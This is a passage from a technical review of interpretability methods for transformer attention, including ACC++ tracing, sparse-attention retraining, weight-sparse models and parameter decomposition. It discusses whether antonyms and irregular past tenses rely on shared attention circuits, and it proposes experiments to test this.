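$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} \propto \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction in the stream at the current token that the head compares with a direction $v_k$ at the attended token. The method then works as follows:

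1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at the current token into what each earlier head, MLP layer and token embedding wrote.
3. Project each of these contributions onto each direction $u_k$. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight after the softmax, and remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.
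5. Do the same for the attended token with the directions $v_k$, then repeat the process for the earlier heads that supplied the signals.

The trace needs one run of the original model and no trained replacement model. Franco and colleagues also include bias terms and rotary position embeddings in the calculation. On the IOI task in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version that didn't model the softmax.

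ACC++ accounts for competition between tokens better than a list of QK attributions does, because it counts a signal only if the signal raises the chosen token's score relative to the others. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses a similar decomposition and traces only positive contributions, although it also found that strongly negative ones help determine when a head doesn't attend.

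Most signals in ACC++ used a single singular direction. This is consistent with the evidence that QK circuits need many dimensions, because ACC++ has an easier task than Lorsa. ACC++ looks for a small change that would stop a head attending to one token on one prompt, while Lorsa has to reproduce the output of a whole layer on any text.

The method also assumes that singular vectors correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) supports this with a small trained model, in which a single relevant pair of features came to produce only one significant contribution. But the number of useful singular directions in a head is at most the dimension of its key vectors (64 in GPT-2 small), and the head may have to handle far more features. When Lee and colleagues trained heads with too few dimensions for their task, different features became mixed.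 Using an automated test, Franco and colleagues could interpret 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

Even circuits that include attention signals can differ within a single task. Franco and colleagues compared IOI circuits by the Jaccard distance between their sets of signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the order of the names. Head 9 in layer 9 copied the right name in both groups, but it received very different signals. In one group, earlier heads had marked the name as the second item in a pair, while in the other, the signals reflected more general features of the sentence structure.

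If antonym circuits behave in this way, tracing attention could reveal more variation between prompts instead of a hidden common mechanism.

### Results on antonyms and the gap for irregular verbs

When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side of the heads they had identified, using the French prompt for the opposite of "petit", "grand" became much less likely. The model began to predict "petit" itself or French near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers concluded that at least two mechanisms contribute.

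This is the most direct evidence so far that a relation feature can act through attention. It is less certain that the heads themselves turn "small" into "large". Antonyms have similar representations, so a head that only copies "small" could also have a positive loading on an edge to "large". As with "hot" and "cold" earlier, the two feature vectors can be written as $m + d$ and $m - d$, where $m$ is the shared part and $d$ is the difference, here at right angles to $m$. If $|m|^2 = 0.8$ and $|d|^2 = 0.2$, their dot product is 0.6. With equal attention and activations, a perfect copying head would promote "small" with a strength of 1 and "large" with a strength of 0.6. A perfect antonym head would do the reverse, so the loading on "large" is informative only when compared with the loading on "small".

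The intervention is evidence for the antonym-head explanation over simple copying. If the heads had only been copying "small", redirecting their attention should not have made the model more likely to repeat that word. The effect could still be indirect, through later layers.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied a version of GPT-2 retrained to attend to few tokens. They also found that "opposite" features influence attention, but in this model the features acted on the keys. Since "large" comes after "opposite" in their prompt, an earlier head could have added the information about "opposite" to the token "large".

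Antonymy can also be in a head's QK circuit, where it determines what the head attends to but not what it writes. Luger and colleagues found induction-like heads that match antonyms, so that "cold" might attend to whatever followed "hot" earlier in the text. If such a head copies the token it attends to, as the one they traced in detail does, it couldn't produce the answer to a question about the opposite of "hot".

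Each antonym result comes from a single prompt. For attention heads to explain low feature overlap, the same heads would have to produce antonyms for many word pairs, including in English prompts with the same wording.

ACC++ would be a practical way to look for such shared signals in Gemma-2-2B, where steering antonyms with SAE features failed. Franco and colleagues have already used it to trace the Dallas prompt in that model. Researchers could use the same template to prompt the model for the opposites of "hot" and "big" and the past tenses of "go" and "sing". If antonyms depend on a common attention mechanism, the same "opposite" signal should reach the same heads for both adjectives.

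Irregular verbs are a harder test for ACC++ because it doesn't trace what made an MLP layer write a signal, and its edges explain attention rather than what the heads write. If an MLP layer looks up "went", the trace might show how the model finds "go" and the request for past tense but would leave out the lookup. A transcoder graph could show the lookup, and comparing the graph with the trace for several verbs would show whether the low overlap comes from attention or from separate MLP features for each verb.

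## Models with sparse attention and circuits read from weights

An attention head in an ordinary model gives some weight to every earlier token, so many heads contribute to each edge of an attribution graph. Draye and colleagues retrained models to attend to far fewer tokens, which leaves fewer heads to trace. In their version of GPT-2, five heads account for most of the step from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and splits its weight matrices into simple parts, which gives attention and MLP layers the same kind of unit. No one has yet used either approach to compare several antonym pairs or irregular verbs.

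### Training attention to be sparse

Penalising the attention weights directly would leave many small ones, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate for every pair of tokens in every head. The gate $G_{ij}$ is open (1) or closed (0), with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$P(G_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

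The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head with all its gates closed writes nothing, which is impossible with an ordinary softmax.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

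The researchers minimise the number of open gates plus $\lambda(L-\tau)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\tau$ is its target, and adjust $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ grows while the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight, and shrinks when the loss is below it, which lets more gates close.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
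| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A rise of 0.02 in the loss means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 2%, and a rise of 0.04 means it falls by about 4%. These falls are small, given that over 99% of the connections were removed. On a text of 64 tokens, the average GPT-2 head uses fewer than ten of its 2,080 possible connections.

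The sparse models also need fewer heads for a given task. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying prompt, and nine for the sparse version.

### Fewer heads behind each edge

The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. They measured a head's contribution to an edge by how much the edge weight changed when they blocked every path through that head. They did the same for single key–query pairs, meaning one head's connection between two token positions.

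The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the dense one to reach 90% of the cumulative attribution for an edge. The reduction in heads matters more here, because the attention explanation concerns whether prompts share heads. Sparsity also cut the time to analyse a graph from several hours to several minutes, which makes it practical to compare many prompts.

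One of the graphs is for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Its replacement score is 0.82, and pruning reduces its features from 459 to 82. Features for "large" connect directly to the output "small", and five late-layer heads carry 80% of that connection. All five read from the token "large" and write to the last position.

The "opposite" features act on these heads' keys. The queries depend mainly on features for quoted text, because the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark. The queries could therefore be the same for any question in this format, including one about a synonym or a past tense.

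Draye and colleagues conclude from attribution scores that the OV circuits of these heads turn "large" into "small". The heads might instead simply copy "large", and no one has yet compared their effects on the two words to rule this out.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

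They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. Each unit in a circuit is a single neuron or a single channel of the residual stream or of an attention head, and each edge is one nonzero weight. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. This figure counts weights, so it isn't comparable with the 16.1 that Draye and colleagues report for key–query pairs.

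The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and nine edges. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and an attention head uses it as a key. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and the head uses it as a value. The query is effectively constant, so the head always attends from the last token to the opening mark and copies the mark's type.

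The circuits for single and double quotation marks therefore have the same units and would have a Jaccard index of 1. A transcoder's activations can't be negative, so it would probably represent the two marks with separate features, which would lower the index. Similarly, if a model represents "hot" and "cold" as opposite values of one signal, some of the low overlap between their graphs may come from the transcoder splitting that signal into two features.

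Making weights sparse reduces capability much more than making attention sparse. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, and they could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger model improves this trade-off.

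A model trained only on Python is of little use for studying antonyms or irregular past tenses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also examines a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, which would be more suitable. It reports that many nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike those in dense models.

### Splitting weight matrices into simple parts

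Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights of a model that has already been trained. They write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The same formula applies to the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and to both matrices of an MLP layer.

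Many such sums are possible, so the method looks for one in which the model needs few subcomponents at a time. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 to 1. Each subcomponent is then multiplied by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so the less important it is, the more its strength can be reduced. Training keeps the importance values low and requires the model's output to stay almost the same, both for random factors and for factors chosen adversarially to disrupt the output as much as possible.

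The adversary matters because two subcomponents may cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to the score for "cold" and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a weaker test. Removing only one changes the score, so this method has to keep both.

The requirement also discourages splitting general units into narrow ones, because the narrow ones would interfere when the adversary switched them on. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Low overlap between subcomponents would therefore be harder to attribute to feature splitting.

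They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In its second attention layer, they found 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents in use. So the layer moves many kinds of content with far fewer rules for where to attend. Most query and key subcomponents span several heads. One pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing its query part greatly reduces that attention in all of them. Comparing whole heads could miss a shared unit like this.

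### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that this prediction needs and found 150. The two strongest contributions to "her" come from different routes:

- The first MLP layer responds to "princess" with a signal associated with women. A value subcomponent in the last attention layer reads it, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". Removing this output subcomponent changes the top prediction to "his".
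- MLP layers detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could follow it.

The last attention layer thus carries the gender to the next position, but the query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token and mostly make the model attend to the previous token. The information specific to this prompt is in the value and output subcomponents, which correspond to the OV circuit.

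The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt, for a Jaccard index of $95/(150+160-95) \approx 0.44$. The shared subcomponents included the verb route, while those that carry the female signal were absent from the "prince" graph. The index is approximate because the researchers pruned the "princess" graph with a stronger penalty. They also don't report the overlap with an unrelated prompt as a baseline.

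They then pruned both graphs again, requiring only that the remaining subcomponents produce the right pronoun when all the others are turned off. Each graph shrank to six subcomponents in two routes, one from the noun and one from the verb.

| Pruning requirement | Princess | Prince | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand adversarial changes to the other subcomponents | 150 | 160 | 95 | 0.44 |
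| Give the right pronoun with all others off | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The small graphs have the same layout but no subcomponent in common. The pruning requirement alone can therefore make two closely related prompts seem to use entirely different subcomponents.

The small graphs also leave out much of the computation. The six "princess" subcomponents raise the probability of "her" to 0.895 when they act alone, and also work for "The lady lost her crown". But when an adversary can vary the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues think the six are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress competing predictions. The larger graph is more robust, with a probability of 0.443 under the same test.

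The attention subcomponents added in this example include generic ones that direct attention and specific ones that carry gender, so the example doesn't support the idea that adding attention would reveal a large shared mechanism. Antonyms may differ, since the model has to find a particular word instead of choosing between two pronouns.

### Does the altered model compute the same way?

A retrained model may produce the same answers in a different way. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40–50% on two tasks. Individual attention connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. The five heads for "large" and "small" show how a model can find an antonym, but the original GPT-2 may do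 it differently.

Even so, the retraining would not automatically make antonym pairs share heads, because the penalty counts open gates and does not directly reward using the same head on different texts. If many pairs did share heads, that would be a real finding about the sparse model, and researchers could then test the corresponding heads in the dense model.

Weight-sparse models differ more from ordinary models, but Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two behave similarly. One of their circuits measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. They also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between their activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the quotation-mark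 signal in a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid retraining, but their subcomponents may still miss part of the computation. When only the important subcomponents are on, the loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training. The missing part could include knowledge of rare irregular verbs. A stronger adversary can still change the output drastically.

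Their graphs may also understate the role of QK circuits, because the edges use gradients, which are small when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. For example, if 99% of the attention is on "hot", a small increase in the score for "hot" raises that share by only about a hundredth of the increase. An "opposite" signal could therefore have a weak edge even if it is responsible for the 99%.

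Model size is a problem for all three approaches. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in a model with 7 billion parameters, but training transcoders for it would have taken too much compute, so their feature graphs cover only GPT-2. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed may be too small for studying antonyms, since it is about the size of Pythia-70m, which had no clear antonym head.

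### Tests for antonyms and irregular verbs

The sparse GPT-2 is practical for testing antonyms because it already has a transcoder. Researchers could build graphs in the same format for many adjective pairs and list the heads that connect each word to its opposite. If the attention explanation is right, the same few heads should recur and promote the opposite more strongly than the original word, and disabling them should reduce performance much more on antonym prompts than on synonym prompts. If synonym prompts depend on these heads just as much, the heads probably only carry the word to the last position. Disabling the matching heads in the original GPT-2 would then show whether the result holds outside the sparse model.

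Weight decomposition is better suited to irregular verbs because it covers attention and MLP layers with the same units. If attention produces the past forms, removing a few value or output subcomponents should harm "went", "sang" and other irregular forms but leave the model able to repeat "go" and "sing". If MLP layers store the forms separately, the model should use the same generic attention subcomponents across prompts to carry the verb forward, and removing certain MLP subcomponents should harm "went" but not "sang". Regular verbs would be a useful control, since removing a shared past-tense signal should affect them too.
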